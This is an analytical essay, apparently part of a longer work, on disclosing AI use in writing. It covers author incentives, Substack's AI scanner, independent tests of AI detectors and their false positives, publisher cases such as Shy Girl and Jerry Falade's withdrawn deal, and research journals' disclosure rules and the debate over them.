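### A full disclosure can still be wrong

Authors who disclose can mislead readers without meaning to. LeeYouk had 15 creators play the editor of an Instagram magazine and post three pictures about a war, each with an account of how AI was used to make it. The disclosure form was far more detailed than a yes-or-no label. Creators had to choose an AI technique from a list and could add its purpose, the model, the prompts and source material, and mark the affected parts of the picture.

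One picture, generated entirely by AI, showed an airstrike. Nine of the 15 creators described it as a simulated scene. Two called it "visual enhancement", which suggests a real photograph with better colours, and one chose "audio cleanup", although a still image has no audio. Six marked no part of the picture as generated, and three marked only some of it.

Another picture, of a strike on a radar, came with no original photograph or record of a chatbot conversation. Nine creators attached images as sources anyway. Three supplied links to chatbot conversations, all of which belonged to other pictures.

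None of these creators had an obvious reason to lie. They were describing unfamiliar pictures in a system they had just met, and a novelist describing her own book would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the records listed techniques, sources and links, which would have looked to a viewer like the results of an investigation. The system checked only whether AI was present, not whether the details were right. An author who wanted to deceive readers could exploit this by writing a long, candid note about using AI for research and spelling, without mentioning the chapter that a chatbot wrote.

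### One author's three choices

Suppose a novelist has kept some AI-generated text in her book, which will earn $10,000 if nobody finds out. Disclosing it costs her $600, if sales fall about as far as the ratings did in the creative-writing experiments. (That is a guess, and the Kindle sales figures can't replace it, because no shopper saw a label.)

If she says nothing and somebody exposes her, she loses $2,000, which is more than she would lose by disclosing. This is in line with Schilke and Reimann's finding about exposure. Their article for the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* also describes a choice between a backlash now and the risk of a worse one later. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment on public health messages with 1,500 participants, found a similar trade-off. Telling people at the outset that AI had generated a message made it less credible but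 preserved the institution's reputation, which suffered if the truth came out later. Audiences who weren't told did not suspect AI when the messages were of professional quality.

An author who registers for a human label pays $10 and loses $5,000 if somebody exposes her. The chance of exposure is 2% whether or not she registers. All these amounts are invented, and the table doesn't include any guilt she might feel.

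| Choice | Nobody finds out | Somebody finds out | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | $9,400 | $9,400 | $9,400 |
| Stay silent | $10,000 | $8,000 | $9,960 |
| Claim human authorship, label adds nothing to sales | $9,990 | $4,990 | $9,890 |
| Claim human authorship, label adds $500 to sales | $10,490 | $5,490 | $10,390 |

Disclosure has the worst average result in the table. If a label is worth as little as the employee's denial was, silence is best, even for a novelist who wrote every word herself, because it saves her the $10. If the label adds $500, lying pays the most.

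A higher chance of exposure would change this in two stages. With the $500 label, lying stops paying better than silence once the chance passes about 16%, but silence pays better than disclosure until the chance reaches 30%. At a 20% chance, authors who care only about money would therefore give up their false labels and say nothing. To make disclosure the better choice if the chance stayed at 2%, the penalty for disclosing would have to fall from $600 to less than $40.

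## AI detectors and two withdrawn novels

The novelist with the $500 label would stop lying if she thought she was likely enough to be caught. Readers of Substack, a newsletter platform, can now catch some lies like hers themselves with a scanner built on Pangram, the AI detector that researchers used to study Amazon's books.

### Substack's scanner

Substack opened the scanner to readers on 21 July 2026. McPhee (2026) explains in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature* that a reader picks "scan for AI text" from a menu at the top of a post and gets a percentage breakdown of human, AI-assisted and AI-generated wording. The scanner covers posts, notes, replies and comments, but only those longer than 100 words and published since the launch.

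Only the person who asks for a scan sees the result, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. This is less of a public accusation than a label on the post, though that person can share a screenshot. Writers can scan their own drafts, report a result they think is wrong, and add a statement headed "How I make this". Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, says he has nothing against AI as such but objects to readers giving their attention to a person who turns out not to be there: "But when I want Claude's opinion, I'll ask Claude."

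The scanner examines only the finished wording. Straight Arrow's *Substack’s new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* points out that the scanner can't detect whether an author used AI for research. It can't detect whether an author used AI for an outline either. Substack also concedes that the scanner can't detect whether anybody took care over a piece. The novelist who got her plot from a chatbot and wrote all 90,000 words herself would presumably pass.

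A journalist tested this more or less by accident. In African Tech Roundup's *The badge says "fully human"*, they describe using Fathom to record and transcribe interviews, Perplexity and NotebookLM for research and fact-checking, and Claude for sub-editing. The scanner rated the article 100% human.

By the journalist's own standard, that was correct. Transcribing an interview or checking a date adds no AI wording to an article. But if Claude changed any sentences while sub-editing, some of the text was AI-assisted and the scanner missed it. The green bar also gave readers no information about the research. The journalist planned to write a "How I make this" statement to cover what the scanner couldn't detect, but readers would have to take that on trust, as they do with a self-certified label.

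### How well people do without software

Most people are bad at telling AI writing from human writing. Dibia summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions and were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poetry did worse than chance, at 46.6%, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Some of this research used GPT-3, from 2020, and AI writing has become much better since.

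Reading for a living doesn't seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers judged academic excerpts. They recognised 57% of the AI-generated excerpts and 64% of the human ones, so they wrongly suspected more than a third of the human writing. In another study in the review, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI-generated mental-health advice from experts' advice.

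Unlike most readers, people who use AI a great deal for their own writing can be good at recognizing AI text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five of them judged 300 nonfiction articles and, by majority vote, got one wrong. They did nearly as well on AI text that had been reworded to disguise it. However, AI companies have since replaced the systems that produced the AI articles, and few readers choosing a book can consult a group of experienced AI users.

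### What tests of detectors have found

The best detectors identify AI writing much better than an ordinary reader does. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and had four AI systems write counterparts of similar length and content. The table shows the false positives, which are human passages that a detector reported as AI-generated.

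| Human-written text | Average length in words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to test it. But Pangram also did well at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where it flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI text, depending on which system wrote it. A free detector called RoBERTa wrongly flagged at least 30% of human passages in every genre.

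Epoch AI, a research group, ran a similar test on the detectors' June 2026 versions. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, or nearly one in ten of the fiction passages tested. All three detectors caught almost everything that AI systems wrote from a simple prompt. When the systems imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10 to 18% of passages, though far fewer in fiction than in scientific writing.

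Pangram's makers claim lower error rates. Max Spero, its chief executive, told 404 Media that the false positive rate is roughly one in 10,000, while The Week's *Pangram* (2026) gives the company's figure as one in 24,000. The independent tests are consistent with both numbers but far too small to confirm either. If a detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 excerpts from novels, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human-written passages without an error.

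Good detectors also disagree about real articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles. The two disagreed on 118, and in 108 of these Pangram reported AI text and GPTZero didn't. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, but one detector must have been wrong each time.

### Short texts, edited texts and second languages

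Detectors are less accurate on shorter texts. Jabarian and Imas found that, on passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested three open detectors, which are weaker than the commercial ones. With its threshold set on 200-token passages (a token is a word or part of one), one of the three, Binoculars, flagged 29% of ten-token human passages. The paper recommends that detectors give no verdict on texts that are too short, as Substack's does below 100 words. A novel is long enough, but a back-cover blurb or a single paragraph that somebody found suspicious may not be.

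Editing is a bigger difficulty for books. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system to improve the prose of 642 research paper abstracts. Among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the improved versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the improved versions. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 49%.

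Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the reader wants to know. An AI system did reword the abstracts, so the detector was right about the wording, but its result didn't show who had done the research. Similarly, a scan could correctly flag many of the retired ship's engineer's 400 rewritten sentences without showing that he spent four years in the archives. Rewriting can also make AI text harder to detect, so an honest author who had AI polish a draft may get a worse result than a dishonest one who disguised a generated text.

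The results for the recent originals were harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 15% of them, including 27% of theology abstracts and 2% of chemistry abstracts. Some of their authors had probably used AI, so Karr and colleagues don't count the flags as false positives. They find that long and academic words, which are hard to avoid in theology, are associated with higher scores.

Readers can add to a detector's errors by treating every trace of AI as proof that AI wrote the text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero when only a plain "AI" verdict counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted as AI. GPTZero's rate changed only slightly with the mixed verdicts included, but it rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its less confident verdicts.

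People writing in a second language have had the most reason to fear detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers, but hardly any essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of those too, so they seem to have been reacting to plain, predictable wording.

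Newer detectors may have largely fixed this. Turnitin, which sells one to schools, reported a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) also warns that a higher score may come from a writer's subject or habits rather than their English. But neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reports results by first language, so the engineer can't assume that an average of zero applies to him.

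### Fifty generated books in a thousand

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations if humans wrote most of the books. Suppose 50 of 1,000 books are AI-generated, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 48 AI-generated books and about 10 human-written ones, so roughly one in six flagged books would be the work of a human author.

The table compares this detector with a reader who does as well as the lecturers and with a detector that has the error rate Spero claims. The lecturers judged short excerpts and might have done better with a whole book.

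| Who checks | Generated books flagged, of 50 | Human books flagged, of 950 | Chance that a flagged book is generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader as good as the lecturers | 29 | 342 | 8% |
| Detector with 1% false positives | 48 | 10 | 83% |
| Detector with 0.01% false positives | 48 | 0.1 | 99.8% |

The detector in the middle row is very useful to a reader who only wants to choose a book. If she avoids the flagged books, she misses only ten of the 950 human-written books. An unflagged book is 99.7% likely to be human-written, up from 95% before the scan. She does little harm by putting a book back on the shelf, and she doesn't have to explain why.

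An accused author stands to lose far more from the same result. If publishers cancelled every flagged book, ten people would lose their contracts for something they didn't do. An 83% likelihood would be a poor reason to ruin somebody, and it isn't the right figure for any particular author, because it leaves out everything else the publisher knows about her.

How often a flag is right also depends on how many of the books are AI-generated. If 400 of the 1,000 were, the detector would flag 380 books correctly and six wrongly, so a flag would be right 98% of the time. If only five were, it would flag five correctly and ten wrongly. A publisher whose authors are nearly all honest should therefore trust a flag less than a publisher that receives a lot of generated text, even if both use the same software.

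Scanning a book in pieces further raises the risk of a false positive. If each of 30 chapters had an independent 1% chance of one, 26% of human novels would have at least one flagged chapter. But the errors are probably not independent. If an author's style triggers a false positive in one chapter, it may do so in all 30, so the false positives would fall repeatedly on a few authors and most would never be flagged. A second scan by the same detector would give those few almost no new evidence.

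In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize with a story he says is "entirely my work". Pangram flagged almost all of it. An error rate of one in 24,000 would make an innocent explanation look very unlikely, but that rate is an average over the texts the company tested. An outsider would need to know how often Pangram wrongly flags stories like his, and the tests described above don't show that.

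### *Shy Girl*

In March 2026, Hachette, one of the biggest publishers in the United States and Britain, cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and discontinued the British edition after suspicions of AI use (The Guardian, 2026). Ballard had originally self-published the book.

Critics alleged that an AI system had generated much of the text. Ballard denied using AI and told *The New York Times* that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it. Hachette's decision is documented, but it has not been publicly established who put any AI wording into the book, how much there was, or whether Ballard knew.

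If her account is right, *Shy Girl* is an example of the honest mistake that a commenter on Friedman's earlier article worried about, in which the first editor used AI and the author signed in good faith. The novelist Andrea Bartz notes in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* that many "human-made" badges rely on the honour system, so *Shy Girl* could in theory have carried one. The badge would have misled readers whether or not the author was lying.

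### Jerry Falade's two-book deal

Jerry Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Fourteen bidders competed for his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and Minotaur, part of Macmillan, won with a two-book offer. Illingworth (2026), in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, says reports of the sum range from $2 million to $2.5 million. On 29 July, his agents at Europa Content withdrew the manuscript.

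Some readers thought Falade's novel looked AI-generated. According to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), an editor accused Falade of using AI to write parts of it. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) claims that nobody had said a machine wrote the book. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless SmarterArticles means that nobody said a machine wrote the whole book, or is referring only to the reason the agents gave.

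Marc Gerald, one of the agents, said they had questioned Falade about AI use while submitting the book and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed, but it did not announce that AI had written any of the novel.

Falade calls himself "completely innocent". He says the story, characters, humour and voice came from him, and that he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages to show how the book developed. He also complained that "no one asked me anything" once the rumours began. That seems to conflict with the agency's statement that it had vetted the book with him, although the two may be talking about different weeks.

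The auction, the withdrawal and the agents' explanation are established, but the use of AI isn't. As SmarterArticles says, the manuscript "failed to be provable". No tribunal heard the evidence, and it seems nobody examined the drafts publicly. Readers who would have liked the novel can't buy it from Minotaur, and they still don't know whether a person wrote it.

### What drafts and writing logs can prove

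Falade was offering process records, the easiest kind of provenance for authors to keep. They include drafts, version histories, and daily logs of what an author wrote and which tools they used. A good record can support the claim that a book developed slowly, with false starts, over a period that fits the work. It can also show that a suspicious sentence was already in a draft from before ChatGPT, which would be close to conclusive.

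A writer's records usually can't show where the words came from. A version history may record that 2,000 words appeared at once, but an honest author who writes in one program and pastes into another leaves the same trace as someone pasting from a chatbot. Dated messages to friends show that the author discussed the plot, but not who wrote the text.

Records of the writing process may do little to clear an author suspected of using AI. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her novel, *Wild Horse Country*, through Pangram and raised suspicions about it. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she denies using AI and says that drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the novel herself. She had given 11 drafts for review, along with character notes and plot plans, but they did not remove the suspicion.

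Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, explains why such material might not show that an author worked without AI, but takes no side on whether O'Connor Mertens used it. An author can write several drafts, get stuck, and give them all to an AI system with a request to repair the plot or fix the pacing, though people tend to imagine her typing one prompt and getting a novel. She would have real drafts and notes, and the more of them she has, the better the help she can get.

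Ten of the 58 flagged books are by humans, so a flagged author has a 17% chance of being innocent. Producing convincing drafts raises that chance, but how much depends on how many of the other authors can produce them too. If, to use invented percentages, 90% of the human authors can and only 30% of the others can, the chance rises to 38%. If Friedman is right and 80% of the others can, it rises only to 19%.

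If an author has no drafts, a checker's estimate of the chance that she is innocent falls to 3% under the first assumption and 9% under the second, even though she may simply have written over the same file for two years. Making records the standard defence would therefore harm untidy authors and those who wrote a book before they knew anyone would ask for records.

Writers can also fabricate records. They could ask an AI system for rougher versions of a finished chapter, put false dates on files, or retype generated text so that the log shows steady work. Copies held by someone else, such as a draft emailed to an editor in 2024 or a file's history on a company's server, are harder to fake, but they prove only that the text existed by a certain date.

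Keeping a record of how a book was written is tedious but takes little time if the author starts early. Illingworth says that a basic record takes twenty minutes. Five minutes of notes after each four-hour session would add under seven hours to a book that takes 320. Reconstructing a record afterwards is much harder. Glorieux (2026) reports in *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* that Thélyson Orélien, the novelist whom Les Éditions du Boréal dropped, gave up compiling evidence for his denial. That isn't an admission, since an innocent person might also give up. Friedman thinks Orélien's early drafts may even have hurt his case, since Boréal's evidence came from them.

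Somebody then has to read all the drafts. Eleven drafts of an 80,000-word novel total 880,000 words, which would take about 59 hours to read at an ordinary speed. No agent will do that for a first novel that may sell 2,000 copies. Agents will sample a few chapters or rely on the Pangram score, so an author who kept every draft may benefit little from it.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Drafts can contain scenes an author cut because they were cruel or too obviously about her sister, and writing logs can show when she was ill. Falade's WhatsApp messages presumably include some from friends who never expected a publisher to read them, and a journalist's early drafts may name a source. Karr and colleagues want universities to look at drafting history before punishing anyone. They also warn universities to follow privacy law before uploading students' work to an outside service, and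 unpublished novels deserve similar care.

### The Authors Guild's advice to publishers

The Authors Guild tested five detectors on ten of its articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored all ten at 0% AI. Originality.ai scored none above 1%, and Grammarly none above 9%. ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion at 66%, and Sidekicker.ai scored every article at 71% or more. Ten articles are too few to measure a low error rate, but they do show that a publisher shouldn't rely on whichever detector comes up first in a search.

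The Guild argues that detectors may mistake polished human prose for AI, because AI systems learned from such prose. This is plausible for the two worst detectors, but the Guild's own results show no sign of it in Pangram, which Friedman says is the detector agents and publishers mostly use. She says complaints about accuracy usually come from people who have tried other software or tested very short passages.

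The Guild's advice would apply even if detectors were accurate. It asks publishers to disclose how they check manuscripts, keep track of their software's current accuracy, and give authors a full and fair chance to answer. It also says that cancelling a contract or pulling a book solely because of a detector's result or an accusation would be a material breach of contract. Publishers had already cancelled several books over supposed AI text by October 2026, when the Guild updated *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026).

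This would help the ten innocent authors in the example but hurt some readers, because a publisher that waits for better evidence will sometimes release an AI-generated novel that its detector had correctly flagged. Friedman describes a sensible compromise, in which the editor tells the author that AI seems to have been used and asks how. An author who had AI tidy her sentences can then say so, and the publisher can decide whether to accept that use and whether to tell readers.

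The advice is hard to enforce. Friedman has not seen anyone sue over these cases. Litigation is slow and expensive, and an author who sued would have to hand over her files and answer questions about them. Guild members who have been falsely accused can ask the Guild for legal help, but its strongest argument, breach of contract, protects only authors whose publishers have dropped them. It does not cover the loss of an agent's support, which both Falade and O'Connor Mertens experienced.

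## Research journals that ask for disclosure they cannot check

Most leading research journals require authors to disclose their use of AI, but have no reliable way to check whether authors comply. Editors and referees (outside experts) read papers before publication, but the arguments and evidence that referees check don't show who wrote the sentences.

### What the rules require

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and the rest didn't mention it. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Almost all journals that require disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing, so an author who discloses such use usually isn't admitting to breaking a rule.

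The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* now requires every published paper to state which AI tools the authors used and for which tasks. Its editors, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), explain in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that they want "transparency for our readers" and think there should be no penalty for using AI. They follow the rule strictly themselves. One discloses having run some Google searches, because Google shows AI summaries with its results.

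Most journals ask for the disclosure in the methods section or the acknowledgements, where any reader can find it. A few collect it in a cover letter or submission form, so readers may never see it, as with the answers authors give Amazon. JAMA, a leading American medical journal, puts it in the acknowledgements. Its August 2026 guidance also says authors should not use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026).

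Authors may struggle to tell which uses of AI they must disclose. Many journals exempt grammar and spelling checks but not "editing", and Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, finds the criteria unclear. Matsubara adds that authors may fear the consequences of reporting AI use or of reporting none. Referees might mark down a polished paper that discloses AI use, but if a paper is awkwardly written, an editor might wonder why its author didn't get help.

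The rules are even vaguer about what happens to authors who break them. Jackson and colleagues hold authors responsible for errors in AI output but mention no penalty for a false statement. The BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, may screen papers for AI text before and after publication, according to Manusights' *BMJ AI policy*. An editor must discover undisclosed AI use before they can reject the paper or, if it is already published, retract it.

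### How many authors disclose

Few medical authors report using AI, even when a journal asks them directly. The BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024, according to *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues. Their published results, in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), show that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports a rate of 2.7% across 82,829 manuscripts at JAMA and its sister journals. The rate there rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

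Readers of published papers see even fewer disclosures. He and Bu found disclosures in only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, about 0.1%. They looked for disclosures of AI writing help in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed any that authors made only to the editor. Their sample also includes papers from journals without a disclosure rule.

Computer scientists and mathematicians disclose far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of those at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Neither conference strictly enforced its policy. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie read all 152 new papers posted to a preprint site in two branches of mathematics during one week of September 2026. In 53 papers, the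 authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself. In eight, they reported using it only for things like language or figures, and in six, they said they had used none. The other 85 had no statement.

Computer scientists disclose AI use much more than doctors do, and stricter enforcement can't explain the difference. Computer scientists may use AI more, and they probably worry less about admitting it to colleagues who use it too.

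The low medical figures don't show how many authors are being dishonest, either. AlFayyad and colleagues compare theirs with surveys in which 28 to 76% of researchers say they use AI. But someone who used a chatbot once last year could say yes in a survey and still honestly report no AI use for a particular paper. In *Author AI Disclosure*, a reply to a reader's letter, the JAMA researchers suggest that authors may disagree about which uses they need to report.

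### Statements compared with detected text

The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes ten of the journals studied, compared authors' behaviour with their text more directly. For *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran 46,500 abstracts submitted between 2021 and 2024 through an AI detector. It flagged 23% of the 2024 abstracts (2,749 of 11,959) and 10% of the methods sections.

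Few of these flags are likely to be mistakes. The detector flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) from before ChatGPT came out. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 would be false positives. But the detector could not distinguish text an AI system had composed from text one had translated or edited, so the figure doesn't show how many authors had a chatbot write their abstract.

The association required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*. Presumably this means 25% of those who had used AI. The association also banned referees from using AI. Flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban began, and then started rising again.

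In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) used the detector Originality.ai to scan 7,251 *JAMA Network Open* articles, published between January 2022 and March 2025, for signs that AI had written more than 10% of the text. The detector flagged 195 articles, only six of which included a disclosure of AI writing help. By March 2025, it was flagging 11.3% of articles.

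This comparison is less reliable than the cancer study. Before AI chatbots became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles throughout, mistakes would account for about 70 of the 195. It also did not flag nine of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed AI help, although some of those authors may have used too little to reach the 10% threshold.

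He and Bu estimate that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it. Their main method estimates the amount of AI text in a large group of papers and can't identify which papers contain it. They also found that AI text spread equally fast in journals with and without AI policies. Some of the policies were probably too new to have had much effect, and most were never meant to stop authors from using AI.

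Counting disclosure statements doesn't show whether they are accurate. The study of computer science conferences found the same disclosure in 95 submissions to ICLR. It was long and covered everything the conference expected, but 95 unrelated teams almost certainly didn't all use AI in exactly the same way. Those papers count as compliant, although their readers learned little from the statement.

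### Krumholz and Turner against the duty

The *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC) no longer requires authors to disclose AI help with writing. In November 2024, the American College of Cardiology's *State of the Art Review Discusses Risk and Potential of AI* still cited JACC as an example of a journal that did. Harlan Krumholz, the editor-in-chief, explained the journal's position in a 2026 editorial: authors answer for everything they publish, whatever software they used to write it. They must still report any AI they used to conduct the research, for example to analyse scans, because it was part of their method.

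Cademartiri (2026), in *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era*, supports Krumholz and adds an argument about fairness. AI helps researchers who write in a second language overcome a disadvantage, and a disclosure rule makes them label that help, while native speakers have the same advantage without labelling it. The cancer journals' figures suggest that second-language writers would do most of the labelling, since authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have used AI.

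Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues that AI disclosure rules burden only honest people. "Authors who follow the rules have to explain themselves", while a dishonest author leaves the box unticked. A detector cannot show whether a paper's argument came from a chatbot. Citing the experiments on creative writing, Turner also worries that disclosure may make a referee suspicious before reading the first page. He expects an author who denies using AI to meet suspicion too.

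Turner also doubts that anyone can set a lasting rule for which uses of AI need disclosure. Nobody needs to hear about a corrected typo, and most people would object if AI wrote the whole results section, but shortening sentences, reorganising paragraphs and tightening an argument fall in between. He still requires his students to disclose AI use because he wants to know what they have practised, but he is increasingly unsure how much he learns from their statements.

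He is right about authors who intend to deceive, but many others are unsure or haven't thought about it. De Bie emailed authors about all 152 mathematics papers, asking them to add a statement if there was none. By the time he wrote up the results, he had 33 replies, and several authors had promised to add a statement to their next version. Asking directly can evidently change what some honest authors do.

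### Kretschmer for a more detailed duty

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures. He helped to select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, which received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Six were obvious, but the other six were harder to spot. Experts scored one of these well after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. SODA guarantees a reading of only the first ten pages. Another team admitted that they had never read their own paper and were testing whether generated papers could fool referees.

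SODA already required disclosure. Kretschmer calls its policy vague and full of gaps, and reports that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined. Even among well-intentioned authors, few gave enough detail to be useful. Turner could fairly cite this as evidence for his side, since a longer form wouldn't have made the people testing the referees more honest. Kretschmer claims only that disclosure is part of the solution.

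Detailed disclosure would help referees most when authors are honest. Suppose a 40-page paper contains 12 lemmas (smaller results that lead up to the main theorem), and a referee has one free day to review it. If the authors write only "we used AI", the referee learns almost nothing about where to look. If the authors write that an AI system proved lemmas 7 to 9 and that they have checked only lemmas 7 and 8 line by line, the referee can start with lemma 9. De Bie recommends roughly this kind of statement, covering which models the authors used, for which theorem or section, and how.

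In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts asks for more than a sentence naming the model that proved three lemmas, because such a sentence assigns credit but doesn't describe a method. The paper calls for a full methods section, which could easily fill a page.

### Referees and outside readers

Krumholz would also want a paper to disclose that an AI system proved one of its lemmas, because that is using AI to conduct research. The disagreement is about authors who did the research themselves and used AI for the writing.

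Krumholz and Turner mainly have in mind an editor or referee, who has to check the evidence and references however the authors wrote the paper. They are largely right about this reader. A disclosure won't fix a wrong calculation, and a referee who has found the mistake doesn't need to know who wrote the text around it. Kretschmer is thinking of overworked referees, who can't check everything and need to know which parts deserve the most attention.

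Neither argument is mainly about readers outside the field. Suppose the woman who was looking for a shipwreck history now looks up a study of a heart drug her father takes. She can't tell whether the statistics are sound, and she can't see the patients' records. She relies on the authors to do the work honestly and on the journal to have it checked.

A reader loses nothing by not knowing whether AI corrected the English in a paper's methods section. She has more reason to care about the discussion section, which explains what the results mean for patients. If a chatbot drafted "these findings support wider use of the drug" and an author left it in without much thought, she will take it for a cardiologist's considered opinion. Krumholz's rule makes the authors answerable for that sentence, but this protects her only if somebody notices that it claims more than the results support. LessWrong's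 moderators had the same concern about statements that their supposed authors may not believe.

The concern is greater for commentaries, which consist almost entirely of expert judgement. In *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries, compared with 2.2% of original research articles. JAMA's rule against generated opinion pieces covers the articles in which outside readers depend most on the author's own thinking, although the journal still can't prove who did that thinking. Krumholz's distinction between writing and research works less well for commentaries, because writing is most of the work.

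### When nobody enforces the duty

An unenforced disclosure rule can mislead an outside reader in a way that no rule would. Without a rule, she would have no reason to read anything into a missing statement. If she knows the journal requires disclosure, she may reasonably take silence to mean that the authors wrote the paper themselves. Suppose AI drafted large parts of 400 papers out of 1,000 (an invented figure), and 25% of those 400 included a disclosure, the upper limit of the rate Price reports. She would then be wrong about 300 of the 900 papers without a statement, or a third. Meanwhile, the researchers who disclosed AI use in the other 100 papers would bear whatever suspicion disclosure brings.

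Journals could reduce the problem by requiring an answer from everyone, including authors who used no AI, as the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* does. An author who wanted to hide AI use would then have to write something false, which is harder to excuse as an oversight than leaving something out. The International Science Council (2026) lists whether to make a "non-empty" statement mandatory among the open questions for a global disclosure standard. The academic publisher Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

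A journal that requires authors to say whether they used AI still needs some chance of catching false answers. Suppose an author believes that disclosing AI use would lower a paper's chance of acceptance from 30% to 27%, and that the journal will reject the paper if it catches a false statement. Hiding the AI use gives the paper better odds unless the chance of getting caught is at least 10%. A journal that asked a random 5% of authors for their drafts and chatbot records would not deter this author, even if it caught every false statement it checked. It would have to check more papers or impose a heavier penalty, such as refusing the author's work for several years.

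Heavier penalties would require better evidence than a detector's score and clearer rules about what counts as editing. Otherwise a journal could punish a researcher who used AI to correct her English and honestly thought she didn't have to mention it.

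## Proposals in the United States to make disclosure a duty

A journal can require authors to disclose their use of AI because they need its approval to publish. A newspaper can print an AI-generated story without anyone's approval, so readers learn that AI was used only if the paper chooses to tell them. In June 2026 the New York legislature passed a bill that would require newspapers to tell readers in some cases.

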